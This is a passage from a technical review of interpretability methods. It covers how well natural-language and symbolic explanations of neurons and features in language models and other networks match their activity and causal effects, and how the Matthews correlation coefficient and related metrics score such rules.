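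The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it often stayed inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, which GPT-4 explained as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on words for big or major ones. In both cases, GPT-4 found a theme in the examples but missed the condition that determined the neuron's activity. Most of the text that the explanations missed had no clear relation to them, but it often had a coherent theme of its own. This would be expected if single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

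The test of use copied activations from one prompt into another (an interchange intervention). In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" while a neuron takes the activation that it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The formal claim is that, for every base prompt b and source prompt s,

answer(b, with the neuron's activation from s) = answer(s)

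This is more demanding than a flip because the answer has to change to one particular value.

They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as naming a country's capital and naming the city where a landmark stands. For each task, they filled a template with at least 30 different strings that the model handled correctly, and made 256 random pairs from the resulting prompts. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, swapped the top K% together for seven values of K from 1 to 100, and counted how often the model gave the expected answer.

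The comparison groups were random neurons and the neurons whose activations best separated the concept's tokens from other tokens. On most tasks, the neurons picked by explanation did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they beat random neurons but did much worse than those picked by activation.

Swapping all the MLP neurons changed the answers on every task, so the concepts were present in the network. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect. Activations were therefore much better than the explanations for identifying the neurons that mattered, although the activation ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron produced the expected change. Redundancy could partly explain this, since other neurons may still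 have carried the original value.

They also doubt that ordinary language is the right medium for explanations. Over 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear which foods count as "related" to pizza. They suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language. Predicates like "the first operand ends in 5" avoid this ambiguity, so a failed prediction is clear evidence against the rule.

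### Rules read from attention weights

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced such explanations with symbolic rules for features in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and used an existing one for the layer's input features. Their rules aim to describe the features' activity, but they derived them from the model's weights, whereas most researchers infer rules from examples.

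An attention head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions in the text. Leaving out constant terms, the activation of an output feature is

activation = max(0, Σᵢ attention(i) × value(i))

Here value(i) is how much the content at position i raises or lowers the output feature. The attention weights add up to 1, and the weight on position i is proportional to the exponential of a score for how well that position matches the current one. Both quantities can be traced to input features. The value score of an earlier feature k measures how much k raises or lowers the output feature, and the attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how much a feature q at the current position draws attention to k.

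A pair with high scores of both kinds gives a skip-gram rule, which returns yes if k appears somewhere before q. One feature in the first layer follows the rule "[If] … [then]". It activates on "then" when "If" came earlier, as in "If you want to take the risk, then".

An absence rule arises when another feature draws attention away from k without increasing the output feature's activation. Friedman and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "com" at the end of a web address, after "://", unless the address contains "twitter". The attention score is higher for "twitter" than for "://", but its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://".

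Suppose, as an invented example, that the match scores are 2 for "://", 3 for "twitter" and 0 for one other token, whose value is also 0. Without "twitter", "://" gets e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, of the attention, and the activation is 0.88 × 0.119 ≈ 0.105. With "twitter" present, "://" gets 26% and "twitter" gets 71%, so the activation falls by three quarters, to 0.26 × 0.119 − 0.71 × 0.007 ≈ 0.026. Almost all of this drop occurs because "://" lost attention. The feature is still slightly active, so a cut-off at zero would not detect the change.

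In a counting rule, the activation depends on how often something appears. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of this kind.

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-position features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients on a small set of training examples. The final description joins the top pairs with OR, so it predicts that the output feature is active if any of those pairs occurs.

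They tested this for 100 features per head. According to the main text, they used the 100 passages with the strongest activations as positive examples for each feature and 100 random passages with zero activation as negative examples, split equally between training and evaluation. An appendix gives 150 of each. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules each describe most features well, but that features in later layers need more rules and still fit less well. A list of 100 rules is a lot to read for one feature. The scores cover only skip-gram rules, since the prediction ignored absence and counting.

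A reader who looks only at strongly activating passages will probably miss an absence rule. The passages that activate the web-address feature may all lack "twitter", but they also lack thousands of other words, so the reader has no reason to single out that one. To find the exception, the reader needs passages that contain both "://" and "com" but barely activate the feature. Random inactive passages seldom contain both, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore favours recall over precision. A rule without "unless twitter" could score almost as well as the complete one.

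Their estimates of how many features have such distractors range from over a quarter in the first layer to a majority of those with skip-gram rules. Between 5% and 25% of passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distractor. In the first layer, they confirmed the effect by adding up to four copies of the distracting token to the start of matching passages. The average activation fell as they added more copies. This is good causal evidence about what makes a feature active, but they never ablated the features, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on them.

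### What a component promotes

A component that activates on one kind of text may promote something quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The two descriptions fit together because the feature promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars, but either one alone would mislead someone trying to predict the other.

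They compared the usual method, which describes a feature from the inputs that activate it most, with two methods based on outputs. VocabProj multiplies the vector that the feature writes by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into logits. This gives each token a score, and a language model summarises the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Because VocabProj uses only the weights, it predicts the feature's effect without testing it. TokenChange tests this effect by fixing the feature at a high activation on 32 random passages and recording which logits change most on average.

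The researchers then ran two tests on each description. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

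Descriptions based on activating inputs scored higher on the input test but lower on the output test than descriptions based on outputs. For MLP neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the usual method, which uses activating inputs, passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj, which uses outputs. On the output test for residual-stream features in Gemma-2, a small Google model, the judge matched 49.2% of the usual descriptions, 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 54.9% of those from TokenChange, another output-based method. Combining all three methods generally worked best on both tests.

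This supports Huang and colleagues' finding that a description of activity can be a poor guide to causal effects, and extends it to newer models and to autoencoder features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, which found that several activity-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. The high pass rates on the input test don't show that the problem of describing activity is solved, because a description passes if one average exceeds another, which is much easier than achieving high precision and recall.

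They compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the other 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description.

Output descriptions also helped to find inputs for supposedly "dead" features, which no passage in a reference dataset had activated. Prompts based on these descriptions activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features in the sample and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. For the features that the prompts activated, the rule "never active" was true only of the dataset.

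The output test has limits. The judgements were noisy, and the researchers did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. Both output methods can describe only effects that the model's vocabulary can express. Amplification also tests what a feature can do when it is forced to be active, while ablation tests what it contributes on prompts where it is already active. A feature could steer the model strongly when amplified and still cause no flips when ablated.

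Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, connect such projections to ablation. They separate the vector that determines when a feature activates from the vector it writes, and project each onto the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers clearly correspond to particular input tokens, and hardly any correspond to output tokens. The pattern reverses with depth, and in the final layer over half the features correspond to a coherent group of output tokens.

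To check these predictions, Liu and Deng set each feature to zero on the one prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the logit more than removing a similarly strong feature without a coherent group of tokens did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. They compared only the size of the change, not its direction. The test shows that a feature affects the token identified from the weights, at least where the feature is strongest, but a rule would also have to predict on which other prompts this happens.

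### Rules for a whole model

When the target is the whole model, faithfulness is the same as fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree. Fidelity is simple to calculate, but researchers may score a different version of a rule from the one people read. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in explanations of graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules. Earlier methods group parts of graphs into abstract concepts, fit a logical formula to the concepts, and show the user a typical subgraph for each one. The developers of these methods calculated fidelity from the concepts, although users see only the subgraphs.

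Geng and colleagues instead apply the displayed subgraphs to new graphs and compare the resulting predictions with the network's. On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, none of the subgraphs from GraphTrail, an earlier method, was chemically valid. No molecule could match them, so the rules assigned every molecule to the same class. This gave a fidelity of exactly 50%, because the measure weights the two classes equally. LogicXGNN, which builds its predicates from neighbourhood structures that occur in the training graphs, had a fidelity of 85%.

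The evidence from a second dataset, Mutagenicity, is weaker. According to the paper's introduction, none of GraphTrail's subgraphs there is valid, but the paper's results give a validity of 62%. GraphTrail's fidelity was about 66% whether calculated from concepts or subgraphs, so this dataset doesn't show the gap the paper warns about.

Rules about components can have the same gap. A clause such as "neuron 212 is above its cut-off" may match a model well, but if a researcher translates it into "the tweet contains a sad word", the translation has to be scored separately. MechaRule's arithmetic predicates avoid the problem because anyone can evaluate them directly on the prompt.

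*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules for language models fine-tuned to classify text for tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. It projects the model's hidden states onto its vocabulary and records which words score highest. Each selected word becomes a yes-or-no variable, and a rule combines the variables to predict the classifier's decision. Averaged over six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on held-out data, and a weighted sum of 16 variables matched 88.8%. With 16 variables, fidelity ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Always predicting the classifier's more common answer would match 50% to 57% of decisions, depending on the task.

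Much of this agreement could come from both the rule and the classifier being right. On the toxicity task, the rule matched the classifier 90.5% of the time and the true labels 84.3% of the time. The classifier's mistakes are more revealing. On the 281 held-out examples it got wrong, the rules made the same mistake 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the true labels, that rate fell only to 63.7%, and overall fidelity stayed almost the same at 88.7%. Fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions therefore added little, although the refitted rules still used variables selected with those decisions.

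Each variable is named after a word, but it can be active when that word is absent from the text. On average, only 9.8% of activations coincided with the named word appearing in the text. In one message, the variable "amazing" was active because of the word "soooo". Likewise, "NOT bad" means only that the projection did not pick out "bad". A reader could therefore misunderstand what the printed rule tests, even though its fidelity is high.

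J-Miner also gives direct evidence that fidelity to a model's decisions can rise while fidelity to its internal states falls. Gao and colleagues kept the rules fixed and trained a small, separate text model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone. With these predictions, the rules matched 91.1% of the classifier's decisions, more than with the classifier's real internal states. When they also trained the text model on the classifier's decisions, the match rate rose to 93.3%, but the text model's F1 for the variables fell from 0.686 to 0.655. It got all 16 variables right on only 17.1% of inputs. The additional errors tended to push the rules towards the classifier's answer.

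Finally, they tested whether the words behind a variable influence the classifier. When they deleted the words at the positions where the rule's most influential variable was active, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often, on average, than after random deletions. In one toxic message, deleting "dark" and "shameless" switched off the variable "hate" and changed the verdict to non-toxic, but it also switched off three other variables. The deletions show that the rule can identify words that affect the classifier, but Gao and colleagues note that this test does not isolate the effect of any one variable. Isolating the effect of "hate" would require changing the corresponding hidden state without changing the text.

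## How the Matthews correlation coefficient scores a rule

Once a researcher has chosen a target, every input has two yes-or-no values, the rule's prediction and the target's true value. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predictions and the true values across all inputs. In the invented example, the prediction for each of the 10,000 prompts is whether the rule "first operand ends in 5 and result at least 90" returns yes, and the true value is whether ablating the channel flips the model's answer.

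### The formula

The calculation uses all four counts from the example: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

With the example's numbers, this is

(420 × 9,320 − 180 × 80) / √(600 × 500 × 9,500 × 9,400) ≈ 3,900,000 / 5,175,900 ≈ 0.75

The formula is Pearson's correlation, the standard measure of how closely two variables follow a straight line, applied to variables that can only be 0 or 1. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average of the rule's answers is its coverage k, and the average of the target is the prevalence p. The product of the two answers is 1 only when both are yes, so its average is TP/N, where N is the number of inputs. The covariance is therefore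 TP/N − kp. A variable that is 1 with frequency m and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), which gives

MCC = (TP/N − kp) / √(k(1 − k) × p(1 − p))

Multiplying the top and bottom by N² turns this into the formula with counts. The top becomes N × TP − (TP + FP)(TP + FN), which simplifies to TP × TN − FP × FN because N is the sum of the four counts.

The second version is easier to interpret because kp is the share of prompts that would be true positives by chance. A rule that returned yes on 600 randomly chosen prompts would catch about 30 flips, since 5% of all prompts flip. The example's rule catches 420, which is 390 more, or 3.9% of the 10,000 prompts. Dividing 0.039 by the product of the standard deviations, 0.0518, again gives 0.75.

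Statisticians call the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) the phi coefficient. Matthews used it in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of lysozyme, a protein, from the T4 virus. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, credit Baldi and colleagues with proposing it in 2000 as a standard measure for machine learning. Some machine-learning papers use "MCC" for a different measure, the mean correlation coefficient.

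### Reading the values

An MCC of 1 means the rule is right on every input, and −1 means it is wrong on every input. A rule that scores −1 is still informative, because negating it makes it perfect. The score is 0 when flips are equally common whether the rule returns yes or no, so the rule's answer doesn't help predict a flip.

A rule can score 1 only if its coverage equals the prevalence. The example's rule returns "yes" on 600 prompts, but only 500 prompts flip in total, so even if it caught every flip it would have 100 false positives and score 0.91. A rule with the same coverage that caught no flips would score −0.06. When flips are rare, a rule whose "yes" predictions are all wrong can therefore score just below zero.

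The formula gives 0/0 if the rule always returns the same answer or if the target never varies. A rule that never returns yes is right on 95% of the prompts in the example, but its MCC is undefined. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty counts with a tiny number and let it shrink, which makes the MCC approach 0. Zero is a reasonable value because a rule that returns yes on only one prompt scores close to it, at 0.04 if that prompt flips and −0.002 if it doesn't.

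Chicco and Jurman make an exception when all inputs fall into one of the four groups. If ablating a component flips nothing and the rule never returns yes, every input is a true negative, and they set the score to 1. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, instead sets the correlation to 0 whenever there is nothing to predict. For rules about components, 1 is a bad choice because every component that does nothing would raise the average score, although nobody has explained anything about it. It is safer to call the score undefined and count such components separately.

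### Two kinds of error in one number

Swapping "yes" and "no" in both lists changes F1 but not the MCC. In the example, the rule's F1 is 0.76 for predicting which prompts flip and 0.99 for predicting which don't, while its MCC is 0.75 in both cases.

The MCC also stays the same if the rule and the target are swapped, which swaps precision and recall. As a result, it is hard to tell from the score which kind of error a rule makes. Suppose a second rule catches 350 of the 500 flips and has 67 false positives. Its precision is 0.84 and its recall 0.70, the reverse of the original rule. Its MCC is 0.755, compared with 0.753 for the original, even though it misses 150 flips and the original misses 80.

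Informedness and markedness measure the two directions separately. Informedness is the rate at which the rule returns yes on prompts that flip minus the rate on prompts that don't. Markedness is the flip rate when the rule returns yes minus the flip rate when it returns no.

| Measure | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 420/500 − 180/9,500 | 0.82 |
| Markedness | 420/600 − 80/9,400 | 0.69 |

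Powers shows that these are the slopes of two regression lines. Markedness is the slope for predicting the target from the rule, and informedness is the slope for predicting the rule's answer from the target. If both are positive, the MCC is their geometric mean:

MCC = √(informedness × markedness) = √(0.821 × 0.691) ≈ 0.75

The two measures always have the same sign because they have the same numerator, TP × TN − FP × FN. When both are negative, the MCC is the negative square root of their product. The review *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* warns about this case.

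Someone who wants to use the rule to predict when a component matters will probably care more about markedness. Powers also warns that the direction in which prediction works better need not be the causal direction. High markedness therefore doesn't show that the properties named in the rule cause the component to matter.

### What a cutoff of 0.70 admits

Researchers sometimes accept a rule only if its MCC reaches a fixed value, and Sovrano and colleagues use 0.70 for MechaRule. Vihinen's *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods* (2012) notes that on balanced data, which has equally many yes and no cases, the MCC reaches 0.5 when 75% of cases are right. If the rule is equally accurate on the yes and no cases in such data, the MCC is twice the accuracy, minus 1, so a cutoff of 0.70 requires 85% of predictions to be right.

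With only 500 flips in 10,000 prompts, accuracy is no longer a useful guide. Each of these invented rules only just reaches 0.70:

| Flips caught | False positives | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.701 |
| 358 | 142 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.701 |
| 500 | 469 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.700 |

A rule can therefore pass while missing nearly half the flips, or while being wrong on nearly half of its "yes" predictions.

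For a rule with no false positives, the score depends only on its recall r and the prevalence p. Such a rule returns yes only on flips, so its coverage and its share of true positives are both rp. Putting these into the second version of the formula gives

MCC = (rp − rp × p) / √(rp(1 − rp) × p(1 − p)) = √(r(1 − p) / (1 − rp))

*Mind your prevalence!* gives a general formula for the MCC in terms of recall, prevalence and specificity (the share of non-flips on which the rule returns no). With no false positives, specificity is 1, and the formula leads to the same result.

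At a prevalence of 0.05, a rule that misses half the flips scores √(0.475 / 0.975) ≈ 0.698, or 0.70 when rounded. This could easily happen if a channel matters for two unrelated, equally common kinds of prompt, and the rule describes one kind perfectly but leaves out the other. The rule then describes half of what the component does, but a reader who sees 0.70 might think it describes the whole component slightly inaccurately.

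The formula also applies to other targets, such as whether the channel is active. In the earlier scenario where the channel was active on exactly the 1,000 prompts whose first operand ends in 5, the rule predicted activity with no false positives and a recall of 0.60. With a prevalence of 0.10, its MCC for activity is 0.76, almost the same as its 0.75 for predicting when ablating the channel causes a flip, even though these are different claims.

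When flips are rare, there is also a shortcut. If the number of true negatives grows while the other three counts stay fixed, the MCC approaches

√(precision × recall)

In the example, the shortcut gives 0.77, close to the exact 0.75. A cutoff of 0.70 therefore requires precision times recall to be about 0.49 or more. Like F1, the shortcut averages precision and recall, but F1 falls further when the two are far apart. For instance, a rule that catches a tenth of the flips with no false positives has an MCC of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.18. For rare flips, the choice between MCC and F1 matters little if precision and recall are similar.

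### MCC against accuracy and F1

True negatives dominate accuracy in the invented example because accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.981, or 97.4%. Recall has a weight of 0.05, so a rule that misses every flip loses at most five percentage points.

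Chicco and Jurman recommend that all scientific fields use the MCC instead of accuracy or F1 for yes-or-no predictions. They support this with six invented medical cases, of which three show most clearly when the measures disagree:

| Sick and healthy people | Sick people identified | Healthy people identified | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 and 9 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
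| 50 and 50 | 47 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 11 and 89 | 2 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

F1 is misleading when 91 of 100 people are sick, because calling nearly everyone sick gives high precision and recall. The same problem would arise with a component whose ablation breaks almost every answer. If 91% of eligible inputs flipped, a rule that always returned yes would get an F1 of 0.95, even though it doesn't distinguish the inputs where the component matters from those where it doesn't.

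When only 11 people are sick, however, the classifier scores poorly on both F1 and the MCC, and well only on accuracy. A component with few flips resembles this case. Chicco and Jurman's examples therefore give a researcher with rare flips a strong reason to avoid accuracy, but only a weak one to prefer the MCC to F1.

They also tested five classifiers on gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A nearest-neighbour classifier had the best F1, detecting 92% of the cancers but recognising only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting had the best MCC, detecting 85% of the cancers and recognising 69% of the healthy people. The two scores do favour different classifiers, but each test set contained only about 12 people, and they published averages over ten runs without standard deviations. The result also doesn't settle which classifier is better, since a doctor who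 wants to miss as few cancers as possible may prefer the nearest-neighbour classifier.

Chicco and Jurman claim that the MCC is high only if a classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. Whether this holds depends on what counts as high. If 1% of inputs flip, a rule with no false positives reaches an MCC of 0.70 by catching 49.3% of the flips, just under half. A rule can also meet both conditions with poor precision. The rule with 469 false positives gets every flip and 95% of the other prompts right, but nearly half of its "yes" predictions are wrong.

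Other researchers would choose different measures. Powers agrees that F1 is flawed because it leaves out true negatives and doesn't correct for chance. His example is a program that labels parts of speech. If it can't tell when "water" is a verb, it can raise its recall and F1 for nouns by always calling the word a noun. But another paper by Powers, *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), recommends informedness when one list is the accepted truth and a single number is needed. For a rule about flips, the list of answers that the ablation flipped is the accepted truth, so by this advice informedness would be the better score.

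When flips are rare, a rule can have fairly high informedness even if most of its "yes" predictions are wrong. Suppose a rule catches 420 of the 500 flips but also returns yes on 950 of the 9,500 other prompts. Its informedness is 0.74, although 69% of its "yes" predictions are wrong. Its MCC is lower, at 0.47, because its markedness is only 0.30. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue for the MCC over informedness, markedness and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity). This example is a good reason to agree with them when people will read the rule as "the component matters here".

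*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) favours the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off for a positive prediction changes, so AUC suits predictors that give graded scores. A Boolean rule has no cut-off to vary, so its curve has a single point and the area under it equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.91 in the example. Chicco and Jurman themselves suggest curve-based measures when no single cut-off is available.

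*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that expected cost is better than the MCC and points out that Chicco and Jurman left it out of their comparison. Expected cost is the average over the inputs of the costs a researcher assigns to each kind of error. The paper also rewrites the MCC as informedness multiplied by a factor, which is √(p(1 − p) / (k(1 − k))) in the notation used here and depends on how often the rule returns yes. The prevalence and the rule's coverage therefore determine how the MCC weights errors, and nobody has chosen those weights for the task.

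The two rules have nearly identical MCCs, but which one is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. If a missed flip counts ten times as much as a false positive, the original rule has a weighted error of 80 × 10 + 180 = 980 and the second rule has 150 × 10 + 67 = 1,567. If a false positive counts ten times as much as a missed flip, the original rule has 1,880 and the second has 820. The first weighting might suit someone searching for every prompt that depends on a component, and the second might suit someone who plans an expensive follow-up experiment on each prompt the rule picks out.

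The subtitle of *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) similarly calls for matching the measure to the problem. Interpretability research often has no specific decision to determine how much each type of error matters. The MCC is a reasonable default in those cases for ranking rules about the same component on the same inputs, but precision and recall are still needed to show what kind of rule each one is.

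### Tests with missing and extra labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures of how well a description matches a neuron's activity. It starts with an imaginary neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The description "animal" has perfect recall but is too general, and "dog" has perfect precision but is too narrow, so a good measure should score "pet" higher than both.

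They test this in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they take a correct description and randomly change half of its "yes" labels to "no". In the extra-labels test, they randomly change "no" labels to "yes" until the number of "yes" labels doubles. Both changes make the description worse, so its score should fall. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

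The same changes applied to the rule in the invented example show what the tests detect:

| Measure | Original rule | Half of "yes" answers removed | "Yes" answers doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.840 | 0.420 | 0.850 |
| Precision | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.354 |
| Accuracy | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.915 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.911 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| F1 | 0.764 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| MCC | 0.753 | 0.524 | 0.515 |

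Adding 600 random prompts to the rule's "yes" answers raises recall slightly, because about five of them are flips. Removing half of the rule's "yes" answers doesn't change precision. Accuracy and balanced accuracy fall in this example, but some of the drops are tiny when the target is rare. If a neuron is active on 0.1% of inputs and a description matches it perfectly, removing half of the "yes" labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005.

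Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers and the output layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They also simulated ideal neurons that matched a description perfectly and were active on anything from about half of the inputs to 0.01% of them. Five measures passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
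- AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall
- F1
- intersection over union, or TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 420 / 680 ≈ 0.62 in the running example. It is lower than F1 but always ranks rules in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Accuracy, recall, precision, balanced accuracy and AUC all failed at least one test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures came from poor handling of rare activity.

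The MCC is not among the 18 measures by name. It is a Pearson correlation, but that alone doesn't mean it passed, because the tests on real units computed correlation from the neurons' graded activations, while the MCC uses yes-or-no values. Converting activations to yes or no discards information, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is why graded measures did somewhat better than binary ones in another of their experiments.

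The simulated neurons, by contrast, have activations and labels that are either 0 or 1, so their correlation is exactly the MCC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published numbers agree with the formula for a rule without false positives. For a neuron active on 10% of inputs, removing half of the labels should lower the MCC from 1 to √(0.45 / 0.95) ≈ 0.688. This drop of 0.312 becomes 0.156 after rescaling, which matches the simulation. The correlation passed both tests at all five activity levels, so the theoretical result applies to the MCC.

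For real units, the evidence is indirect. F1 and intersection over union passed on binarized activations, and the MCC behaves much like F1 for rare targets. But although F1 passed the missing-labels test 94% of the time on average, it passed for only 57% of the final-layer neurons in one image classifier. The graded correlation passed for 99% of those neurons, and nobody has reported the MCC's pass rate for them.

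In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each measure scored correct descriptions higher than wrong ones, using units whose correct description they already knew, such as the output neuron for a particular image class. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.67 for recall. This experiment also used graded activations, and output neurons may be easier to describe than the hidden components that researchers usually ablate.

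Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed both tests, but its score for recognising correct descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons. This shift doesn't change what the neurons respond to, and the other measures' scores stayed the same. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first.

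The tests also alter labels at random, whereas the errors in real rules are systematic. To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real categories, such as a broader class of objects from a dictionary database, and the same measures mostly did well. The invented rule gives a similar result. Dropping the condition "result at least 90" makes it too general. If none of the 400 added prompts flips, recall stays at 0.84 while the MCC falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

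## When a high score misleads

A rule's MCC depends on which inputs the researcher tests it on, how many inputs there are, and how many other rules the researcher tried first. A rule can score above 0.70 for reasons that have little to do with the component, and a useful rule can score well below 0.70.

### The same rule at different flip rates

The rule in the invented example catches 84% of the flips and has a false-positive rate of 1.9%, meaning that it wrongly returns yes on 1.9% of the prompts that don't flip. If both rates stay the same and only the prevalence changes, 10,000 prompts give these results:

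| Prevalence | Flips | Flips caught | False positives | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,200 | 95 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 500 | 420 | 180 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 42 | 189 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The score falls because false positives come from prompts that don't flip, and the last row has 199 such prompts for every one that does.

Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, list this behaviour as a disadvantage of the MCC because it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. They take the point from Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, who nonetheless prefer the MCC to its rivals. Defenders of the MCC see the behaviour as correct. A rule that is wrong four times out of five when it returns yes is a poor guide to when the component matters, and the score should reflect that. Informedness is 0.82 in all three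 rows, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

The fall in score is correct if the score describes how far a reader can trust the rule on these prompts. It is misleading if a researcher compares two components with flip rates of 5% and 0.5% and concludes from their scores of 0.75 and 0.39 that the second has a worse rule. A fixed cutoff has the same problem. At a flip rate of 0.5%, the example's rule would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1.9% to about 0.3% to reach a cutoff of 0.70. A study that keeps only rules above the cutoff will therefore tend to keep components with high flip rates.

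To make a fair comparison, the researcher can work out what each rule would score at a common prevalence p, using the earlier formula in which the MCC is informedness times √(p(1 − p) / (k(1 − k))). The rule's coverage k at that prevalence is

k = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

This assumes that the two error rates don't change, which is often false. For example, if zero replacement produces more flips than mean replacement, the additional flips may be on prompts that the rule doesn't cover. But the formula still shows how much of a difference in scores prevalence alone can explain. If the example's rule scores 0.39 on new prompts with a flip rate of 0.5%, its error rates may not have changed, whereas a score of 0.20 would mean that something besides prevalence has changed.

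### Choosing the test inputs

Researchers often change the prevalence themselves, usually to save computation or to include enough positive cases in a test. They commonly use equal numbers of positives and negatives, which raises scores and can change which rule scores highest.

Suppose the example has a second, broader rule that catches 490 of the 500 flips but also returns yes on 760 of the other prompts. On the full set, most of its "yes" predictions are wrong. The researcher then tests both rules on all 500 flips and a random 500 of the 9,500 non-flips:

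| Test set | MCC of the original rule | MCC of the broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 prompts | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 500 flips and 500 non-flips | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The broad rule scores higher on the balanced test because balancing removes all but about 40 of its false positives without reducing its advantage in recall.

Weighting can correct this. Each sampled non-flip stands for 19 in the full set, so the broad rule's 40 false positives count as 760 and its MCC returns to 0.59. But the corrected score is less certain. The original rule would average nine or ten false positives in a balanced sample but could by chance have four or 16, so its weighted MCC could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.84.

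Another common design combines the inputs on which a component is most active with some random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random inputs. Adding extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.92% of real units on ordinary random samples, but for only 60.26% with the top-and-random design. On units with known descriptions, the score for ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

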